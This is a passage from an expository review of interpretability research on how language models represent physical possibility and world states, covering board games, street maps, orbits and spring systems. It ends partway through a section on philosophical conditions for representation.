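A language model gives any sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The simplest test is whether a possible sentence gets a higher probability than an impossible one. Michaelov and colleagues ran this test on dozens of models with up to 14 billion parameters. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and the same sentence ending in "stamp". The table gives an example of each kind of pair and the share of 154 pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable, which would be 50% by guessing.

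| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% |

The models did worst when the impossible word suited the topic and the possible word did not. No model scored above 43% on those English pairs, or above 50% on a smaller set in Mandarin. Training either made little difference to these scores or lowered them. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the score for pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 43% before training to 92% after, while the score for pairs like "guest" and "medication" fell from 46% to 29%. The models also favoured common words over rare ones, although how common a word is does not affect whether an event is possible.

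This is only indirect evidence about physical rules. All the impossible sentences give a lifeless thing a role that needs a living one, so in the scheme above they are closer to inconceivable than to impossible. The probability of a sentence also differs from the probability of the event it describes. A model trained to predict text should assign a high probability to a medical word in a sentence about a cure, regardless of what it represents about who can discover things.

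Hu and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested their own phrases on five neural models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion. In every model, average surprisal (the negative logarithm of an ending's probability) rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. A model that only counts word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories, so the neural models must do more than reproduce how often phrases occur. Kauf and colleagues (2023) had also found that impossible sentences, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", are less probable overall than merely unlikely ones.

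The two sets of results are compatible. Topic and possibility usually favour the same word, so models score well on average, but Michaelov and colleagues chose sentences in which topic and possibility conflict. A sentence's probability combines both influences into one number, even if the model represents them separately.

### Directions for what can happen

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a separate representation. They gave models pairs of sentences based on the 70 sets, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." For each of the six pairings of categories, they computed a difference vector, which is the difference between the two categories' mean activations at the full stops. They chose the layer for each vector by cross-validation within the same sentences.

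To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation extended further along the vector. This is easier than labelling a single sentence because it requires no threshold and anything the two sentences share cancels out.

The study covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and compared the vectors with three other classifiers. One used the probability of the whole sentence, and another used random directions. The third took the first three principal components of activations for ordinary Wikipedia sentences and used the one that best separated the categories.

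The vectors were tested on three other collections of sentences, which contain different kinds of impossibility. The impossible events in the original sentences break laws of physics, while one test collection includes events that violate biology, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings". The original inconceivable sentences put an abstract noun where a concrete one belongs, while the other two test collections put an inanimate thing where a living one belongs. One of these two collections supplied the English sentences in Michaelov and colleagues' study.

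In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on all five pairings of categories in the new collections. They also beat the random directions and principal components. The models' representations of "impossible" or "inconceivable" events therefore extend beyond the kind of violation used to find the vector.

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors transferred less well and were worse than sentence probability at distinguishing probable sentences from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that the smaller models have no single direction covering both abstract nouns and misplaced inanimate nouns. A vector that detected only abstract nouns would fail in the same way, because "laptop" is as concrete as "teacher".

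The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. Only five models are above it, and four of the six below it are versions of GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and trained on much less text than recent models. The other two, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, are recent, but with only two small recent models it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

The distinctions also emerged in a consistent order, whether the team compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early and late stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B:

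1. inconceivable events from all the others
2. probable from impossible
3. probable from improbable
4. improbable from impossible

Hu and colleagues found that improbable and impossible events were also the last to separate in the sentence probabilities of an earlier OLMo model. Young children, too, tend to call improbable events impossible. The resemblance may arise simply because any system that learns easy distinctions before hard ones would probably follow much the same order. A model can distinguish "yesterday" from "ice" in many ways without any physics, but "snow" and "fire" are both concrete nouns, so it has to relate them to chilling to tell them apart.

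### Where people disagree

People often disagree with the researchers' labels, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict what share of people would put each sentence in each category. They described each sentence by its positions along three vectors, one each for probable versus improbable, improbable versus impossible, and impossible versus inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression to people's answers for all sentences but one, predicted the answers for the remaining sentence, and repeated this for every sentence.

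On three sets of human judgements, these predictions were closer to people's answers than the other classifiers' predictions were. They also identified more accurately which sentences people disagreed about. The table gives some of the team's examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who call an event possible.

| Someone is about to... | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability | People |
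|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The sentences about staying awake are a good test because they differ only in the unit of time. Like people's answers, the predictions from the vectors fall as the time gets longer, while those from sentence probability hardly change. However, these are selected examples, and the regression that turns positions into percentages was trained on people's answers to similar sentences.

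### Physics or oddness?

A vector that separates snow from fire might encode what heat does, or just how odd a sentence sounds. To find out what the vectors encode, Lepori and colleagues compared where sentences fall along them with human ratings, including ratings of 2,000 short sentences for qualities such as how easy they are to picture.

The results were least clear for improbable and impossible events, the pairing that matters most for physics. Positions along the vector for this pairing correlated with how likely an event is, how easy it is to imagine, whether the sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical. Since grammar is unrelated to the laws of nature, the vector probably measures general oddness to some extent. The vector for impossible and inconceivable events correlated mainly with how easily people can picture a sentence and how much it makes them think of physical objects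 and places.

A single scale of oddness can't fully account for how people sort events into four categories, though. Removing any one of the three vectors from the regression made its predictions of that sorting worse. Fewer vectors were enough to predict the simpler choice between possible and impossible.

Adversarial pairs, in which a misleading cue favors the wrong answer, are a more direct test. In some pairs, the inconceivable sentence contains the word that suits the topic, as in "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", while the merely improbable one ends in "traveler". Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs, but the difference vectors were reliable. In other pairs, both sentences contain the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The vectors were reliable here too, so they depend on more than which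 words are present.

Principal components did well on the first kind of pair but not on the second, possibly because they detect whether a sentence ends in a person or a thing. A direction that favors sentences ending in a person would pick the right sentence for the traveler and the microscope, but the wrong one for the teacher and the laptop, where the sensible sentence ends in "laptop." The difference vectors succeeded on both kinds of pair, so this shortcut is a less likely explanation for their results. It remains possible, because the two kinds of pair involve different categories and therefore different vectors.

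None of these adversarial pairs involves a law of nature. The misleading cues conflicted with the rule that research needs a person or an organisation to fund it. The evidence that the vectors resist such cues is therefore strongest for the inconceivable category, which has least to do with physics. Stories like the one about Marissa's sweater would provide the missing physical test, since the psychologists who wrote them made the workable and unworkable options about equally related to the rest of the text. Lepori and colleagues suggest writing sentences that break different physical laws and checking whether a model represents each as impossible.

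### Steering towards the impossible

To test whether the vectors affect what models write, the team multiplied them by 5 and added them to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. Asked to finish "Someone protected the garden with a", Gemma-2-2B normally suggested a fence or a net. Its suggestions included a cloud, a song and a virus with the vector for impossible events, and included a smile with the vector for inconceivable events.

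Other completions fit the vector's category less well. With the "impossible" vector, Gemma wrote about measuring furniture using a laser or a camera, both of which can work, and Llama wrote about treating a wound using "French". With the "inconceivable" vector, Llama still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat.

The steering was judged only by how surprising the completions were to the unmodified model. Surprisal rose in the expected order, from no steering to improbable, impossible and inconceivable. But garbled text is also surprising, and there was no comparison with steering by a random vector of the same size. Having people sort the completions into the four categories, without knowing which vector produced them, would be a better measure. Lepori and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

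### Components for floating, bouncing and melting

Physical rules might instead be visible in which parts of a model handle physical reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) searched six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters for neurons that matter for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

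In one of the nine physical tasks, the model has to answer "floats" or "sinks". It reads that Ravi dropped a hollow rubber duck into the bath, or that he dropped a heavy iron chain into a swimming pool. Other tasks ask whether something bounces or breaks, dissolves or settles, or melts or freezes. The team estimated each neuron's importance with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching:

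importance = (z − z′) × g

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activity for the duck and for the chain, and g is how much the model's preference for "floats" over "sinks" changes per unit of activity. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for the duck and 0.5 for the chain, and g is 0.4, its importance is 0.6. The activity of a neuron that responds to the word "bath" may differ just as much between the two sentences, but if it has no effect on the answer, the neuron's importance is zero.

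For each task, the team listed the most important 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 per model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.7% between physical tasks and 4.7% between a physical task and a task from another domain. For lists of equal length, these averages correspond to about 23% and 9% of each list's neurons being shared.

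The team then ran each task with the neurons from another task's list set to the activity they would have had for the opposite answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons important for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

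Changing the neurons that matter for floating also impairs judgements about bouncing or melting, by about four times as much as it impairs tasks in other domains. After such changes, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and Han and colleagues report that the pattern also remained when they controlled directly for how similar the prompts are in meaning.

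This is good evidence that the models use partly shared components for physical questions, but weaker evidence that those components implement physical rules. More than three quarters of the important neurons differ between a typical pair of physical tasks, so the results show no sign of a single general physics engine. Seven of the nine tasks also share a format in which the model reads two solved examples and then a new case. Subtracting z′ from z removes neurons that respond only to the format, but not neurons that match the new case to one of the examples.

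The cases may be too easy. "Hollow rubber" and "heavy iron" suggest the answer, so a model could rely on stored associations between materials and outcomes. A heavy log and a small coin would be a harder pair, because the log floats even though it weighs far more.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

A physical rule also determines which details are irrelevant. For example, an object's kinetic energy depends on its mass and speed, not on the size of the room. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested whether models ignore such irrelevant details. They wrote 155 physics problems, each in four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra program to prove that the detail can't affect the answer.

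One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second. The problem also includes the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but it assigned this answer a probability 2.8 times lower for the largest floor than for the smallest.

The team measured the largest drop across the versions of a problem:

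drop = max [log p(answer | first version) − log p(answer | other version)]

A model counted as sensitive to a problem if this drop was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive to 50.0% of the 140 problems in the main test and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 22.9%. Only 25 problems affected both models, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem.

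The largest effects came from misleading numbers that nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, and mentioning a torque of 6.9 newton-metres in a separate machine reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 23,000. In another, an irrelevant wall temperature of 18°C made an answer of 18 newtons ten times less probable. Across all the problems, closeness to the answer had almost no linear relationship with the size of the drop in probability, so the effect is concentrated in near matches.

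These results show that irrelevant details can affect a model's computation even when its answer is right. They do not show that Qwen puts the floor area into its formula. The size of the drop can also exaggerate the error. For the torque problem, 6.9 is the right answer rounded to one decimal place, so a model that shifts probability from "6.928" to "6.9" may have solved the problem correctly and then copied a number from the text.

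A probe on Qwen's activations could predict which problems Qwen was sensitive to before it answered them. Given a random pair of one sensitive and one insensitive problem, the probe scored the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 73%, a difference too small to be reliable. The probe may therefore detect little more than that uncertainty.

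The causal evidence is stronger, at least for Qwen. Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 problems with large drops. This more than cancelled the drop, leaving the model more confident with the misleading number than with the original one. Nearly all of the effect came from one of the four heads, and accuracy on 40 other problems stayed about the same. Random changes of the same size removed only 2% of the drop, but disabling heads at a different layer removed 37%, so the effect is not entirely specific to layer 16. The same procedure had no reliable effect at the places they tested in Llama or in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

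## Systems whose true state is known: board games, city streets, orbits and springs

In games, street networks and simple physical systems, a short program can compute the exact state after every step and list the steps that may follow. A researcher can therefore check a probe against the true state at every step, and can work out in advance what a model should do after a change to its activations. With an ordinary paragraph, nobody can write down everything that is true in the scene, so it is often unclear what a model would have to represent to continue the text.

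Most of these models, however, are not language models in the usual sense. Three of the four in the table were trained only on sequences that the system produced, not on English text. They can show what a transformer can learn from next-token prediction, but a general language model learns from text in which board games and orbits are a tiny part.

| System | True state | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
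| Othello | the contents of 64 squares | Othello-GPT | lists of moves only |
| Manhattan | the taxi's intersection and destination | "TaxiGPT" | routes only |
| Planets | masses, positions and velocities | a 109-million-parameter transformer | coordinates only |
| Springs | masses, positions, velocities and stiffness | Qwen3-14B | general text, with no extra training |

### Othello: from "black" to "mine"

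In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board. A new disc turns over any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, not the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

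Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that begins at C5, one of the four possible openings.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 25% on a network with random weights. Linear probes always got at least 20% wrong. For a while, the linear probes' poor results looked like a serious exception to the idea that models store properties as directions.

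In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. The model could, for example, store +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's.

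| Player to move | Disc on the square | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 |
| Black | white | −1 |
| White | black | −1 |
| White | white | +1 |

Black and white discs both have an average reading of zero. Giving a linear probe a second number for whose turn it is (+1 for Black, −1 for White) does not help. Whatever weights it uses, its scores for a black disc on Black's turn and on White's turn add up to the same total as the two scores for a white disc, so no threshold can separate the colours. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the numbers and recover the colour.

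With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. This result also helps explain the earlier linear score of 75%. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

Both teams tested whether the model uses this board by editing the activations so that one square appeared to have different contents. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and measured the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed.

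| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, with a non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most persuasive case. They cannot have appeared in the training data, so the model must be computing legal moves from the contents of the squares.

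The model's internal board does not fully explain its play. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the model sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. From then on, filled squares outnumber empty ones and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model uses more than one method at once.

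In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on the game, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout and had similar board features. But a running record of the current state is more useful in Othello than in most text, because every next move depends on the board. A story about boxes may never mention their contents again, which may be one reason why CodeLlama-13B kept no such record in the box-tracking task.

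### Manhattan from the outside

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Players can use any column that still has space, and they continue until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

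The team then trained three transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation, and a third on random walks. All three did well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection correctly 91% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

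A stricter test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. The random-walk model scored 0.50 on this "compression" test, where 1 is perfect, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The opposite test checks whether a model accepts different continuations in different situations. The random-walk model was almost perfect on it, while the others identified less than a quarter of the continuations that should differ.

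Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained many streets that do not exist, including some that ran in impossible directions or passed over others. As a control, they randomly changed turns in valid routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone does not explain why the model's map was so inaccurate.

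Detours exposed the same weakness. When the team replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model completed only 8% of trips validly. The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 74% of trips when the team replaced three quarters of its turns at random, and 51% when the replacements were the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability.

Othello models differed in a similar way. A model trained on random games did well on both stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the team forced unusual moves. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict them without learning much about the rest.

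The study also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and for the compression score they had to judge which further statements were allowed, a less familiar task than solving the puzzle.

### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a very different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction for that intersection. By comparing new activations with these directions, they could identify the correct intersection at least nine times out of ten for 99.6% of the intersections.

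They tested whether the model uses the directions with a kind of teleportation. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and T is another intersection one move from the same destination but in a different direction. The team edited the activation at a single layer:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses them, it should now choose the turn that leads to the destination from T. In 200 such scenes it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and never without an edit. Across the whole map, the edit usually worked for 94% of the intersections the team could test.

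To test whether the model also represents the streets between intersections, the team inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. Linear probes could also predict where each legal turn leads, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the targets were shuffled.

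The model also represents the direction of its destination. Removing this representation cut the share of long trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of turns were still legal. Following the streets and heading towards a destination are therefore partly separate abilities.

A model with such a good map can still take impossible turns because it sometimes misidentifies its current intersection. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in superposition, mostly within 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48°. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, interference can make the signal for another one stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one.

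These mistakes happen mostly in situations that are rare in training. The trips used to reconstruct the map had a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar trips, states at least 60 moves into the ride and 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of the total but produced 57% of the impossible turns. Such mistakes may also damage a reconstructed map more than random ones, because several turns in a row can be consistent with the wrong location.

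To test this explanation, the team added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with unlikely detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but the compression score is still far from perfect, even though the edit supplies the true intersection, which the model would normally have to work out. Losing track of position is probably a major cause of the failures, but not the only one.

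The defence also applies only to models trained on random walks, as the team's own comparison makes clear.

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Next intersections read by probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with variation | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

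The other two models still seem to have incoherent maps. But Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that could read the current intersection from those models more than 90% of the time. The position may be present in a form that simple averages miss, although a probe's success would not show that the model uses it.

For the random-walk model, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define a recovered world model by its outputs. The model must accept exactly the sequences that the real streets allow, and it does not. The internal evidence shows that it fails because it uses its map unreliably, which a test of outputs alone could not have distinguished from having a bad map.

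### What a model learns from a few examples

Another way to test what a model has learned is to train it briefly on something new. A person who knows how gravity works should need only a few examples to learn a related quantity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in what they call an "inductive bias probe", although the method does not read activations. Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples allow many.

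For Othello, the team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the model on 100 labelled games. They then collected its predictions for other games and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. Two measures summarise the predictions:

- **Respecting state:** how often the model gives the same label to two games that lead to the same board
- **Distinguishing state:** how often it gives different labels to games that lead to different boards

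Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game did not improve either score. Boards that the trained model failed to distinguish tended to have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model groups boards by what can happen next and does not rely on the full board.

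This seems to conflict with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, but the test is unusual because its labels are assigned at random to whole boards and have nothing to do with the individual squares. A model that represents the board square by square would naturally give similar answers for two boards that differ in one disc, which lowers its score on the second measure. The low score for respecting state is harder to dismiss, since the same board should get the same label whatever the order of moves. The activations probably also contain information about the order, and the model can come to rely on it during brief training.

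The same study found that knowledge of the game did transfer to more natural tasks. When the transformer had to learn which player has more discs on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights.

A model can group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. In the taxi model, the directions that represent intersections with the same legal turns lie close together, yet the model can usually tell those intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this arrangement makes confusing two intersections less harmful, because a turn that is legal at the wrong one will often be legal at the right one too.

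### Orbits without gravity

The main use of the inductive bias probe was on planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

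Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model on the coordinates of the planets. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of the model on small sets of examples in which the answer was a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

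Next, they trained the model to predict the force itself. When it was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions were poor. They also trained it on thousands of other systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. With a simple method that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

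A planet's own mass is a possible problem because it has almost no effect on the orbit, so a model that sees only coordinates could not infer the mass or, therefore, the size of the force. To address this, the team revealed the force at two points on each test orbit, so that only distance varied. The results were still poor, as were those of a second model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The strange formulas are good evidence that the model did not learn Newton's law, but weak evidence that it has a different law for each set of planets. A search for a formula always returns something, and if the predictions are inaccurate, the winning formula can easily vary from sample to sample.

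A small experiment with general models gave similar results. The prompt gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but did not label these values as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

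*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the orbit model receives numbers. The model divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treats each interval as a separate word with a random starting vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate positions, a model cannot calculate the distance that Newton's law requires. Later layers might still work out the positions in another form, which is plausible given the model's near-perfect predictions.

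In a simpler system with one coordinate, the quality of the learned positions followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to its training inputs, which made it less sensitive to its own errors. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. When it could use only the most recent positions, its activations represented forces.

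Newton's laws explain why a short history is enough. Over a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends only on the current position and the sun's mass. A model with two or three recent positions has too little data to fit an ellipse reliably, but it can estimate the acceleration. With a long history, the ellipse predicts the orbit just as well, and nothing in the training rewards the model for representing a force. The absence of Newton's law in the original model may therefore reflect what the task required more than what a transformer is able to learn.

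### Three masses and two springs

General language models can also predict physical motion from numbers in a prompt. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, used Qwen3-14B without any further training. They simulated three masses in a line, connected by two springs. The total energy of this system is

E = Σ mᵢvᵢ²/2 + Σ kᵢ(lᵢ − dᵢ)²/2

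The first sum is the kinetic energy of the three masses, where m is each mass and v its velocity. The second is the potential energy of the springs, where k is a spring's stiffness, l its natural length and d its current length. As the masses swing, energy changes back and forth between kinetic and potential, while the total stays the same.

The prompt described Qwen as a physics simulator and listed the three positions at 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 successive time steps, but not the masses, velocities or stiffness. Qwen then predicted the position of the third mass for 32 more steps, with the true positions of the other two supplied at each step. Its forecasts improved with longer histories. With short ones, it often reproduced only the rough pattern of the oscillation.

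At each step, the team recorded the activation just before Qwen wrote the third position. They then calculated how closely each of the activation's 5,120 numbers correlated with energy and other quantities. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. These correlations peaked in the middle layers and grew as the history became longer. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models had a higher peak. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 had different patterns across their layers, so the peak in the middle layers does not hold for all models.

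Two comparisons support the idea that these correlations reflect physics. Random values on the same scale as the energy correlated less strongly with the activations. The team also compared 20 successful forecasts with 20 failed ones. Correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were stronger in the successful forecasts, and correlations with the third mass's position were stronger in the failed ones.

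Neither comparison is conclusive, because total energy is constant during a run, so 20 runs provide only 20 different values, however many steps they contain. If 5,120 unrelated numbers were each steady within a run, we would expect the best of them to correlate at more than 0.7 with 20 random values. A fair control would assign one random value to each run, since values that change at every step are much easier to beat.

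The failed forecasts also failed in a particular way, with the predicted position becoming nearly constant. Qwen read these flat predictions as input at the next step, so its activations would have differed from those in successful forecasts even if it had represented the physics equally well in both. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be specific to this kind of failure.

A more basic difficulty is that the positions in the prompt do not determine total energy. A 1 kg mass on a spring with stiffness 4 newtons per metre completes a swing in 3.14 seconds, and so does a 2 kg mass on a spring twice as stiff. If both swing 10 cm to either side, their positions are identical at every moment, but their energies are 0.02 and 0.04 joules. The masses and springs varied randomly between runs, so no model could have worked out each run's exact energy. An activation that tracked the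 width of the swing would still correlate with energy.

### From correlation to use

To find out whether the correlated activations matter for the forecast, Song and colleagues used gradients, much as Han and colleagues did to rank neurons. For each number in the activation, they calculated

attribution = h × g

where h is the number's value and g is how much the log-probability of the digits Qwen wrote would change per unit of h. The result is roughly how much the log-probability would fall if the number were set to zero and the relationship were a straight line.

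They sorted the 5,120 numbers by their correlation with a physical quantity, divided them into groups of up to 64, and compared each group's correlation with its attribution. Groups with higher correlations had larger attributions in successful forecasts, most clearly in the middle layers, but there was little relationship in failed forecasts. There was also little relationship for the third mass's position and velocity, even in successful forecasts. The team takes this as a sign that Qwen uses energy-related information instead of merely copying numbers from the prompt.

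This evidence is weaker than that from Othello or the taxi model, where an edit produced the moves that the new state allowed. The analysis ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative, so a group can score highly by making the chosen digits less likely. It also estimates the effect of a tiny change, and a larger change could have a different effect. Most importantly, a number that correlates with energy also encodes other things, and we can't tell from its attribution which of them affects the forecast.

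A linear probe tested on new runs would be a better way to look for energy, because models tend to store quantities along directions rather than in single numbers. The probe would need to outperform one that receives only the last few positions, since potential energy depends directly on the distances between the masses and kinetic energy depends on how quickly those distances change.

The team decided against steering because they were unsure how to build a direction for a physical quantity that varies continuously. Heinzerling and Inui's experiments with birth years and populations suggest that such directions can be built, although theirs also changed other answers. Energy would need an especially careful test, because a simulator can compute the next positions without it, from the current positions, the velocities and the spring forces.

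One test could compare two histories in which the third mass ends at the same place and speed, but the rest of the system has more energy in one than in the other. Qwen's next few predictions should be similar for both histories, and its later ones should differ. If copying only the energy component from one run to the other changed the later predictions as the equations require, and a random change of the same size did not, that would be good evidence that Qwen uses the component.

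## Whether such representations amount to understanding

Suppose researchers found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how heavy things are, and could shift the activations along it to make the model output "a sponge is heavier than a brick". Some philosophers would conclude that the model represents weight. Others would reply that a system that has never lifted anything has only learned how people use the word "heavy". The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what representation and understanding require.

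### When an activation is about a brick

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The table applies them to the imagined direction.

| Condition | What it requires of a "heavy" direction | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Readings along it differ between heavy and light things | Fit a probe |
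| Exploitability | The rest of the model could make use of the difference | Fit a simple probe, then intervene |
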